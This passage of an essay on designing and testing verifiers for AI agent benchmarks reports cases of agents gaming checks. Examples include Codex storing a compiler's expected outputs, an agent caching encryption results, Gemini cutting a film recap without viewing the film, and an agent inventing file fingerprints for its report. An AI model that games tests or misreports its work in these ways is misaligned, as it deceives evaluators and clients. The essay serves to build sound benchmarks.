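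Averaging over the whole picture gives little weight to small details. Suppose a client wants a photo made warmer and a small logo removed, and the logo accounts for 1 of the 10 units of difference between start and target. An agent that matched the warmth exactly but left the logo would have a closeness of 0.9 and pass. The benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks only adjust the whole picture. Local retouching would need a separate measurement of the retouched area.

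The method also requires a target. It therefore works for reproducing a look, such as making every photo in a shop's catalogue match the first, but not for open-ended tasks like the kettle advertisement, which has no single right answer.

### Matching the result to the source material

Even when a video brief has no target video, it supplies footage, and a checker can test whether the agent used it. Timeline-Bench's code identifies which supplied clips appear in a video and where. An agent therefore cannot meet a requirement to use particular clips by generating new footage or downloading similar footage from elsewhere. It could still pass by submitting a finished advertisement cut from the same clips, so designers also need to keep that reference away from the agent.

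Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, a set of 100 post-production tasks designed with 20 industry professionals, use the source in several other ways. In the repair tasks, the agent gets a video with a fault in one part, such as background noise or a colour shift. For each measurement M, the score is

s = (M_output − M_broken) / (M_reference − M_broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the noise level is −20 decibels in the broken video and −60 in the hidden reference, an output at −50 scores 0.75. For faults in sound or picture, the reward combines the score inside the faulty section with one for the rest of the video:

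reward = 0.9 × s_inside + 0.1 × s_outside.

An exact copy of the broken video scores zero. The second term penalises an agent for altering parts that were already clean, but it can remove at most a tenth of the reward. An agent could therefore run heavy noise reduction over the whole soundtrack, dull all the clean speech and still score 0.9.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), a study of everyday app and workplace software tasks, names two requirements. The postcondition is that the requested result exists, and the frame condition is that nothing else has changed. A repair has a clear frame condition, but an open-ended request for a new look has almost none.

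Other repair tasks have faults in the timeline, such as shots in the wrong order. The agent reports which sections it removed or moved, and the program compares that list with the correct one. The list counts only if the delivered video contains those changes. The tests that passed the hollow fast-food game did not check what was reported against what appeared on screen.

Cao and colleagues also removed the sound from all the clips in their shot-selection tasks. For each place in a storyboard, the agent chooses between the original clip and two AI-generated decoys that differ from it in one respect, such as the camera angle. The decoys could not keep the original sound, so an agent could otherwise have found the right clip without looking at any of them. To discount guessing, the score is (r − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), where r is the share of correct choices, so random picks average zero.

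One of their runs shows how little source matching can prove. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make a 60-second narrated recap of *KNEAD*, a six-minute comedy about a housewife and an alien. It cut four clips at fixed times, wrote the narration from the brief alone, and added a synthetic voice, some generated tones as music and a title card. It extracted still frames but never opened them, so it made the recap without seeing any of the film. The result met the structural requirements, and all its film clips were genuine. To catch this, a check would have to test how the parts relate, such as whether the picture shows what the narrator is describing. The benchmark relies on people to answer such questions, with about 30 yes-or-no items per task in this family.

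### Inputs the agent has not seen

If the artifact is a program, the checker can run it on new inputs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own code, gives agents public checks for practice but grades most tasks on different, hidden cases. This prevents the shortcut Codex took when it stored a compiler's expected outputs in a table.

Even when a test hides its inputs, a solution can avoid the work if those inputs repeat. One task in the benchmark measured the speed of an encryption function in BoringSSL, a cryptography library. The timing test called the function repeatedly with the same input, so a solution could store the first answer and return it each time. This gave a 194-fold speed-up, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The test now changes the input on every timed call.

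A checker can't rerun a finished video with different inputs. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, a guide based on reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) suggests asking for software that produces the answer instead of the answer itself, because software is easier to test. The kettle company could ask for a script that turns any folder of product footage into a one-minute video, and the checker could run it on footage of a toaster. For photographs, the agent could deliver a set of adjustments, which the checker would apply to other pictures from the same shoot.

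Testing a script on hidden inputs changes what the task measures. The company wanted only one video, and a good general script may make a duller kettle video than an editor who chose each shot. Hidden inputs suit games and batch editing better, but even there they test only what the checker measures, so a program like the hollow game might pass.

### Milestones and rules about method

A checker can also examine the steps that led to the result. For *CutVerse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals record themselves doing 186 editing tasks in seven programs, including Premiere Pro and Photoshop. Software divided the recordings into milestones, such as an effect appearing on the right clip, and the professionals corrected the milestones. To grade an agent, model judges answer questions about whether it reached each one. An agent that misses any milestone fails the task, even if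 its final file looks finished.

Milestones can show where an agent failed, but they do not always explain the final result. In audio and rhythm editing, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 92.9% of the milestones but only 33.3% of the tasks. If every failed task missed at least one milestone, the tasks must have averaged more than nine milestones each. Otherwise, some tasks must have failed for reasons that no milestone covered. In timeline editing, the same model passed slightly more tasks (60.0%) than milestones (57.7%), which can happen when a few long tasks contain most of the misses.

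The model judges agreed with professional creators on 98–99% of 300 runs, which is good evidence that the judges apply the milestones correctly. It doesn't show that every good editor would reach those milestones, which come from recordings of particular experts. An editor who took another route to an equally good result might skip one of them.

A more careful check of the final state often gives similar protection. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, accepts any route to the right state but lists near-misses that must not count. In one task, the agent has to filter a table of invoices for late payments in euros. It fails if it sets the same filter on the neighbouring table of orders, or if it chooses the filter without pressing "Apply".

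*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) combines a check of results with rules about method. The benchmark covers 200 programs, from office software to medical imaging. A model judge sees screenshots of the whole run and marks a checklist for the task. It also gets facts that the agent does not, such as the true location of a tumour in a scan. On 60 runs, this judge agreed with people 93.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a judge that gave a single verdict and 43.3% for verification programs written by a model.

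The judge then applies three integrity rules:

- The agent must have used the intended software.
- It must have reached the result through the software's own interface, not by editing its files directly.
- It must not have exploited anything left in the environment.

Breaking any of the rules reduces the score to zero. In about 3,000 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the rules flagged 21 high-scoring runs, and 15 of those flags were correct. The other six runs would have lost a high score unfairly. This loss is small overall, since the 21 flagged runs were only about 1.5% of the high-scoring runs. But checking the flagged runs cannot show how many shortcuts the rules missed.

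In one flagged run, on a forensics task, the agent worked through the program correctly but then invented file fingerprints for its report, although the real ones were on the screen. Comparing the reported fingerprints with the real ones would have caught this without any rule about method. In another flagged run, on a statistics task, the agent mistyped a number, so the program displayed a wrong result, but the agent reported the correct answer, which the program had never shown. Checking only the answer would have passed this run. Whether it deserved zero depends on whether the score should measure knowledge of statistics or use of the program.

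### When a strict check rejects good work

One objection to all these designs is that creative people break rules for good reasons. An editor may repeat a shot as a joke, hold a silence for six seconds or ignore the usual order of steps. A strict checker marks all of these as faults, so agents trained against it would learn to avoid them.

Experience with software supports the objection. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had coding agents turn old code back into working programs, found 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 made the verifiers reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Even strict checks did not guarantee that agents had used the intended kind of numerical method, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that passing their "exact" checks showed this.

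Bercovich recommends testing outcomes and leaving the method open. One Terminal-Bench task required file permissions that let only certain people perform certain operations. Some tests tried the operations as different users. Others checked for particular permission settings, and might have rejected different settings that had the same effect. Bercovich also objects to tests that check for a particular software library when the task doesn't require it.

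In *Good Benchmarks*, a later essay, Bercovich (2026) traces many such faults to verifiers that authors wrote by working backwards from their own solution. If an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, the author must either make the verifier accept all of them or tighten the instruction. Tightening the instruction is usually easier. For submission D, the kettle company could either state a frame rate in the brief or accept any normal one. *Multi-step SWE* applies the same principle by deriving the instruction and the verifier from a single source, such as an official specification.

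Looser comparisons also create risks. *Veritas* instructs models writing verifiers not to use exact matching unless the task requires it, and recommends alternatives such as checking that the answer contains the expected value. But the agent that printed the whole τ-bench database exploited this kind of check. A safer check allows different formats but requires the value to be in the right place. For example, it could accept "1 minute" or "60 s" as the length, but only in the length field.

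Bercovich accepts rules about method only to prevent cheating. GoldiBench fits this exception well, because it checks the project file to confirm that the edit is real and then accepts any permitted settings. The integrity rules in *Gym-Anything* restrict honest agents more, since they also rule out a script that edits the program's files correctly, and the milestones in CutVerse are more restrictive still. Both are reasonable if the score is meant to show that an agent can operate the software. They would be poor rules for the kettle company, which has no reason to care whether the agent cut its video in Premiere Pro or with a script.

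Testing outcomes leaves open how to handle matters of taste. *Good Benchmarks* asks for programs that are almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions, and rejects tasks such as "make this game more fun" because the grading would be subjective. By that standard, a program could check most of the kettle brief, but not whether the video is good enough to publish. Cao and colleagues similarly had experts rewrite criteria such as "good pacing" as questions that a grader could answer from the video and the brief, and they rewrote or removed any item that was only a matter of preference between two plausible edits.

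Gupta and colleagues kept a test of quality despite its limits, and that seems the better choice for advertising. A benchmark that left out taste would be more reliable and harder to dispute, but it would give submission C full marks.

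## Testing the checker before release

Designers often learn that a check is too strict or too lax only after agents have run on it. They can find out earlier by testing the verifier on submissions whose correct verdict they already know. It must accept a known solution and good alternatives to it, and reject an agent that does nothing, damaged copies of the known solution, and deliberate attempts to cheat. Designers should first confirm that the known solution passes, because a verifier that rejects everything would also reject every damaged copy.

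### A known solution must pass

Benchmark designers call a task's known solution an oracle. If the verifier rejects the oracle, the task may be impossible, the environment broken or the verifier wrong. In each case, designers can't learn anything about an agent from its failure on that task.

Gupta and colleagues use two oracles for each task in Timeline-Bench. The first, the crude video of joined or looped shots described earlier, tests the delivery checks. These checks should measure only format, so a bad edit of the right length has to pass them. The second, the professional reference edit, tests the content and brief checks and passes all of them on every task. The crude video could not be used to test these checks, because a loop should fail the one for repeated footage.

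Neither oracle shows that a whole task is passable. The quality test requires a positive margin over the reference, so even an exact copy of the reference would normally fail. Agents passed every test on 21 of the 56 tasks, so those are passable. No agent passed any of the other 35, and each of those could be either very hard or impossible.

Designers should also submit the oracle solution to the verifier the same way an agent submits its work. In GoldiBench, Yang and colleagues replayed the hidden edit as a program for all 500 tasks. For the 426 tasks that agents can also do with mouse and keyboard, they then used a script to enter the edit through the software's own windows. Every replay passed, but some dialogs rounded the values and left a colour difference of up to 3.4, close to the limit of 4.

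Evaluators who borrow a benchmark need to rerun its reference solutions on their own machines. *Veritas*, a November 2026 study of verifiers written by models, ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In 22 tasks the solution failed its own tests, in ten it got no verdict, and in one the environment did not build. The study attributed these problems to its own set-up and excluded all 33 tasks. Without these runs, it could have counted half the tasks as failures for any agent.

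### An agent that does nothing must fail

A no-op agent takes almost no compute to run and exposes verifiers that pass an agent that does nothing. Heo and colleagues used one when they built MMTB, after turning 163 scenarios into candidate tasks. Automated checks confirmed that each task's environment built, its media files downloaded, its oracle passed and a no-op agent failed. They then ran baseline agents to find tasks that were too easy, and reviewed the rest by hand for trivial shortcuts, unrealistic set-ups and duplicates. These steps left 105 tasks.

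The 58 missing tasks include duplicates and easy tasks, so 58 is not a count of faulty verifiers. An easy task can have a sound verifier, and removing the task lowers every agent's score. Surprising results in pilot runs are still worth investigating. Zhu and colleagues point out that agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut there.

A submission can contain a file even if the model does nothing, because the workspace may start with one in the required place. One task in *Veritas* is to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The workspace contains a placeholder program that always outputs the plate's centre. One machine-written verifier checked only that the output was a valid point on the plate, so it accepted the untouched placeholder. Another verifier simulated damage at three known points, each 5.7 centimetres from the centre,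 and required outputs within 3 centimetres of the damage. The placeholder failed that test and the reference solution passed it. In a video repair task, the equivalent shortcut is to submit the broken video unchanged.

The researchers also ran a no-op agent on the second version of τ-bench. It got full marks on 23 airline tasks, so the repairs apparently did not remove the weakness it had exposed earlier.

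### Good alternatives must pass

The oracle is usually the solution that the verifier's author had in mind, so a verifier that passes it may still reject other good work. For the kettle video, the designer could export the reference edit at several ordinary frame rates and swap two shots whose order the brief leaves open. A second editor could also make a version without seeing the first. The frame-rate exports alone would have exposed the fault that caused the verifier to reject submission D.

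*Veritas* describes how to generate alternative solutions automatically by adding a harmless step, such as an extra look-up, to the reference solution. None of the checkers for the 146 tasks from τ-bench's second version rejected such an alternative. This is only mildly reassuring, because these alternatives hardly differ from the reference solutions.

The same audit also found problems in MCP-Atlas, where a model judge grades answers to 500 tool-use tasks. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it graded the same answer twice, so inconsistency rather than wording may explain some of the 47 rejections. Designers can separate the two problems by submitting each known answer several times. The judge also misapplied the 5% error limit in its prompt, which a program would apply correctly. It failed values that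 were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

### Damaged copies must fail

Gupta and colleagues test whether their checks reject bad videos by introducing one fault at a time into real edits. They mute the sound, black out the opening, reorder sections or freeze the picture. Each of these single-defect controls should fail the test aimed at its fault. If a video had two faults, a rejection for silence could hide a broken test for scene order.

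The fault must also exceed the test's limit. A designer can submit one control just below each limit and one just above it to confirm that the code applies the limit correctly.

Some deliberately damaged copies of correct results still meet the task's requirements. *Veritas* made 133 altered versions of correct Terminal-Bench results by cutting the end off the solution script or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Inspection by hand showed that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, in many cases because the cut had removed only something like a printed message. The other ten, on six tasks, exposed real gaps in the tests. The tests therefore accepted about 10% of the copies that were actually wrong, but a designer who skipped the inspection would have put the rate at 33%.

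The researchers also tested the controls themselves. On two of the benchmarks, they deleted one check at a time from the verifier and required each deletion to change at least one verdict. If a designer deletes the voice-over check from the kettle verifier and every verdict stays the same, the controls include no video that fails only because it lacks a voice-over, so the designer doesn't know whether that check works.

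### Turning the damage up and down

To test the verifier, Yang and colleagues weaken or exaggerate each GoldiBench task's hidden edit by varying amounts. They multiply each setting's distance from its neutral value by a factor k and render the result. If the hidden edit raises the exposure by 1 unit, k = 0.5 raises it by half a unit. A candidate task enters the benchmark only if the verifier passes the edit at k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 and rejects it at k = 0.5 and k = 1.5.

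This is one of several checks on each candidate. The table lists the checks in the order they ran and, for each, the number of candidates whose first failure was on that check.

| Requirement | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|
| The start and target pictures differ clearly, without blown-out or crushed areas | 1,581 |
| Leaving out any single step makes the edit fail | 2,777 |
| The edit passes at 0.9 and 1.1 times its strength and fails at 0.5 and 1.5 | 703 |
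| Shifting the average colour, or a standard colour transfer, fails | 838 |
| Two models judge that a professional would deliver the target | 207 |
| Other reasons, such as rendering errors | 368 |

Of 7,093 candidates, 619 (9%) survived. The most common fault was an unnecessary step, which would have let an agent leave out part of the work and still pass. Discarding nine in ten candidates is practical here because models write them, but a benchmark that commissions real productions, such as Timeline-Bench, could not afford to discard so many.

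Tests that were not used in this selection give better evidence about the verifier. The verifier rejected the reversed edit on all 500 final tasks. Yang and colleagues also searched for the closest imitation of each target that could be made using only tools absent from the hidden edit, and the verifier accepted one of the 500 imitations.

Between the chosen strengths, the right verdict is less clear. At 0.75 times the strength, the edit passed on 26–42% of tasks, depending on the program. At 1.25 times, it passed on 34–48%. The study's one human rater agreed with the metric and with each of the model judges on only about half of these borderline edits. Such edits make poor controls because the correct verdict is unknown, but they can help set the threshold. The pass mark that best matched the rater was a closeness of 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.83, so the mark of 0.75 is reasonable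 but not precise.

Strict selection might also leave a benchmark unlike real work. Yang and colleagues tested this on edits that photographers had shared online with their settings. Models that saw the target and the list of tools passed 2.5% of the real edits and 2.3% of the generated ones. These similar rates are only limited evidence that the benchmark resembles real work, because both are close to zero and the real edits included only the 160 of 312 that had passed the same checks.

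### Someone must try to cheat

Damaged copies contain the faults that a designer thought of, but a person or model trying to cheat looks for others. Before accepting a task for AgenticVBench, Cao and colleagues run good and adversarial submissions through the task's scorer. They look for submissions the scorer cannot read, credit given without work, and worthless work that scores above zero.

Under their rule, an exact copy of the broken video scores zero. A re-encoded copy is not exact, but its undamaged parts are still nearly perfect, so it might earn some of the tenth of the reward that depends on those parts. A tester should therefore submit both copies.

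Reading a checker's code can quickly reveal possible defects, but they still need testing. For *Veritas*, a model examined the checkers for 82 tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and reported 723 possible defects. A second model, told to refute them, rejected all but 158. The researchers tested 70 of the findings with actual submissions, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on the researchers' machines, so they had no sound baseline.

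One confirmed defect was in a task on survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long patients live. The evaluator searched the submitted script for five text patterns but never ran it, and a single line of unused code could contain all five. It passed a submission whose survival times were random numbers. Designers can look for more defects with the automated attack-and-repair loops described earlier.

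### Crossing out the assertions that check only form

A designer can find many format-only passes by hand. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, asked agents to write new benchmark tasks, and scored a task at zero if its verifier did not check the result. To test for this fault, they suggest listing every assertion in the verifier, crossing out each one that a well-formed file of wrong values would satisfy, and seeing what remains.

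Suppose the kettle company also wants a log of its 20 minutes of raw footage that records when the lid, spout, handle, base and switch first appear. A verifier for the log might contain these assertions.

| Assertion | Would a file of invented times pass? |
|---|---|
| The log exists and opens as structured data | Yes |
| It has five entries with the five correct names | Yes, because the brief gives the names |
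| Every time is between 0 and 1,200 seconds | Yes |
| The entries are in order of time | Yes, if the agent sorts its inventions |
| The stated gap between the first and last entries matches their times | Yes, because the agent can subtract |
| The spout appears within one second of 412 seconds | Almost certainly not |

Only the last assertion remains, so the verifier checks just one fact in five, although it looks thorough. An agent that found the time of the spout and made up the other four would pass. The assertion about the gap only compares the agent's numbers with one another, but it is the easiest to misjudge because its arithmetic looks like a test of accuracy.

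To fix this, the checker should compare all five times with known values. The designer should then submit two logs, first the invented one and then one with one correct time and four invented ones, and confirm that both fail.

For a video task, the well-formed file with wrong values is a playable video with the wrong pictures and sound. It passes all four of Timeline-Bench's delivery tests. Crossing out those tests is harmless because the content and brief tests remain.

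An assertion that survives can still have other weaknesses. If the footage contained a clip named "spout_0652", an agent could get the right time from the filename, since 412 seconds is 6 minutes 52 seconds. Luo, Wang and colleagues treat answers that are readable in the instructions or workspace as a separate fault. The method also finds only false accepts. If the spout appears in a reflection at 300 seconds, a careful agent might log that time instead, and the verifier would reject a defensible answer.

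### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around the two requirements introduced earlier, outcome validity and task validity. A reader can infer ability from a score only if both hold. Running the checker on known good and bad submissions mainly tests outcome validity, so a copied advertisement could pass the whole procedure.

The task validity part of the checklist covers whether designers have cleared leftover files between runs, isolated the agent from the answers and frozen the environment so that a changing website cannot alter the task. It also recommends an automatic oracle. For outcome validity, the requirements depend on the type of verifier. Designers who compare final states have to include every state that success could produce, and also check things that should not have changed. If they use a model as a judge, they need evidence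 that it is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people. A third part covers how to report and interpret scores when a benchmark cannot meet a requirement.

Zhu and colleagues drew up the checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and then applied it to ten. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. Experiments showed that KernelBench overstated success by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed too many errors, and that WebArena overstated it by 5.2% because of loose text matching.

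The evidence that the checklist can improve a benchmark comes from CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues used it to revise during development. The revision reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. Nearly all of that reduction seems to come from fixing the faulty search for the word `SLEEP` described earlier, so similar improvements shouldn't be expected elsewhere. The checklist also gives one point for each satisfied item, however much damage its absence would do.

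### When a model writes the verifier

Writing and testing a verifier for every task is slow, so researchers have tried giving the job to models. The harness in *Veritas* gives a model the task and its starting files, but no reference solution. It also provides a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of rules from several professions, and nine principles for writing verifiers.

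On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the verifiers built with Veritas rejected 97% of the no-op submissions and 89% of the damaged copies, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Seven ordinary harnesses using the same model accepted between 30% and 42% of the reference solutions. These figures count a missing verdict as an error. Veritas gave no verdict on 7 of the 189 submissions but failed to accept 18 reference solutions, so it must have rejected at least 11 of them outright.

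A checker this strict distorts scores badly. For an agent that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks, with a = 0.45 and b at most 0.11, the formula gives a reported success rate between 18% and 25%.

Many of the false rejects come from guesses about what the right answer must be. In one airline task, a customer asks to use her full free baggage allowance. A verifier written in Claude Code rejected a booking with one free bag, on the assumption that a basic-economy ticket included none. But the customer was entitled to one bag as a silver member. When the researchers added Veritas's materials to Claude Code, the model found the rule in the library and its new verifier accepted the booking.

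Extra information did not help by itself. On τ-bench's second version, agreement with the official verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.56 for the ordinary harness and 0.79 for Veritas. When the researchers removed Veritas's writing principles but kept its evidence list and rules, agreement fell to 0.25 because the model wrote more assertions and rejected more correct runs.

The official verifiers in the same study more often made the opposite mistake of accepting faulty solutions. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 official verifiers gave full marks to the official fix with one block of changes missing. Designers who use a machine-written verifier should therefore focus on testing it with valid alternative solutions, while those who inherit an official verifier should focus on testing it with damaged copies of the correct solution.

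A verifier can also store an answer that is correct only for the data its author saw. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this with 48 tasks in an issue tracker, a chat service, a file store and a calendar. Two DeepSeek models wrote verifiers for the original data. The researchers then changed the data so that the same instruction required a different result.

In one task, the agent had to leave a plot's status unchanged. The researchers changed the starting status from "Active" to "Dormant", but one verifier had stored "Active" as the expected value, so it rejected work that kept "Dormant" and accepted work that wrongly changed the status back to "Active".

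The table shows the results on the changed data. The last row for each model is a model judge that examined every submission afresh.

| Model | Method | Valid work accepted | Invalid work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Verifier written for the original data | 89.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Verifier written for the changed data | 91.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Model judge | 100% | 5.2% |
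| DeepSeek Pro | Verifier written for the original data | 88.5% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek Pro | Verifier written for the changed data | 90.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Pro | Model judge | 97.4% | 2.1% |

For some valid work, the verifier made no decision or hit an error. Even so, these verifiers accepted about twice the share of valid work that those in Veritas did. The tasks are probably the main reason, since changes to a record in an app are easier to specify than the output of a long programming job. The models could also debug their verifiers on the original data.

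Stored answers were uncommon, but tests on the original data would not have found them. Of the 172 verifiers that made no mistake on the original data, nine made one on the changed data. The equivalent test for the kettle checker keeps the brief and replaces the voice-over recording. A checker that has stored the old transcript will then reject a correct video.

Ning and colleagues also checked whether such tests predict what happens when a verifier decides which work to release. They paired verifiers with agents in 44 cases and resumed each agent's run from two saved points. Both runs delivered correct work in 32 of the 33 cases where the verifier had made no mistake on the changed data, but in only 1 of the 11 where it had made at least one. The sample is small, and harder tasks may have led both verifiers and agents to make mistakes, but a gap that large is good evidence that testing a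 verifier in advance is worth the effort.
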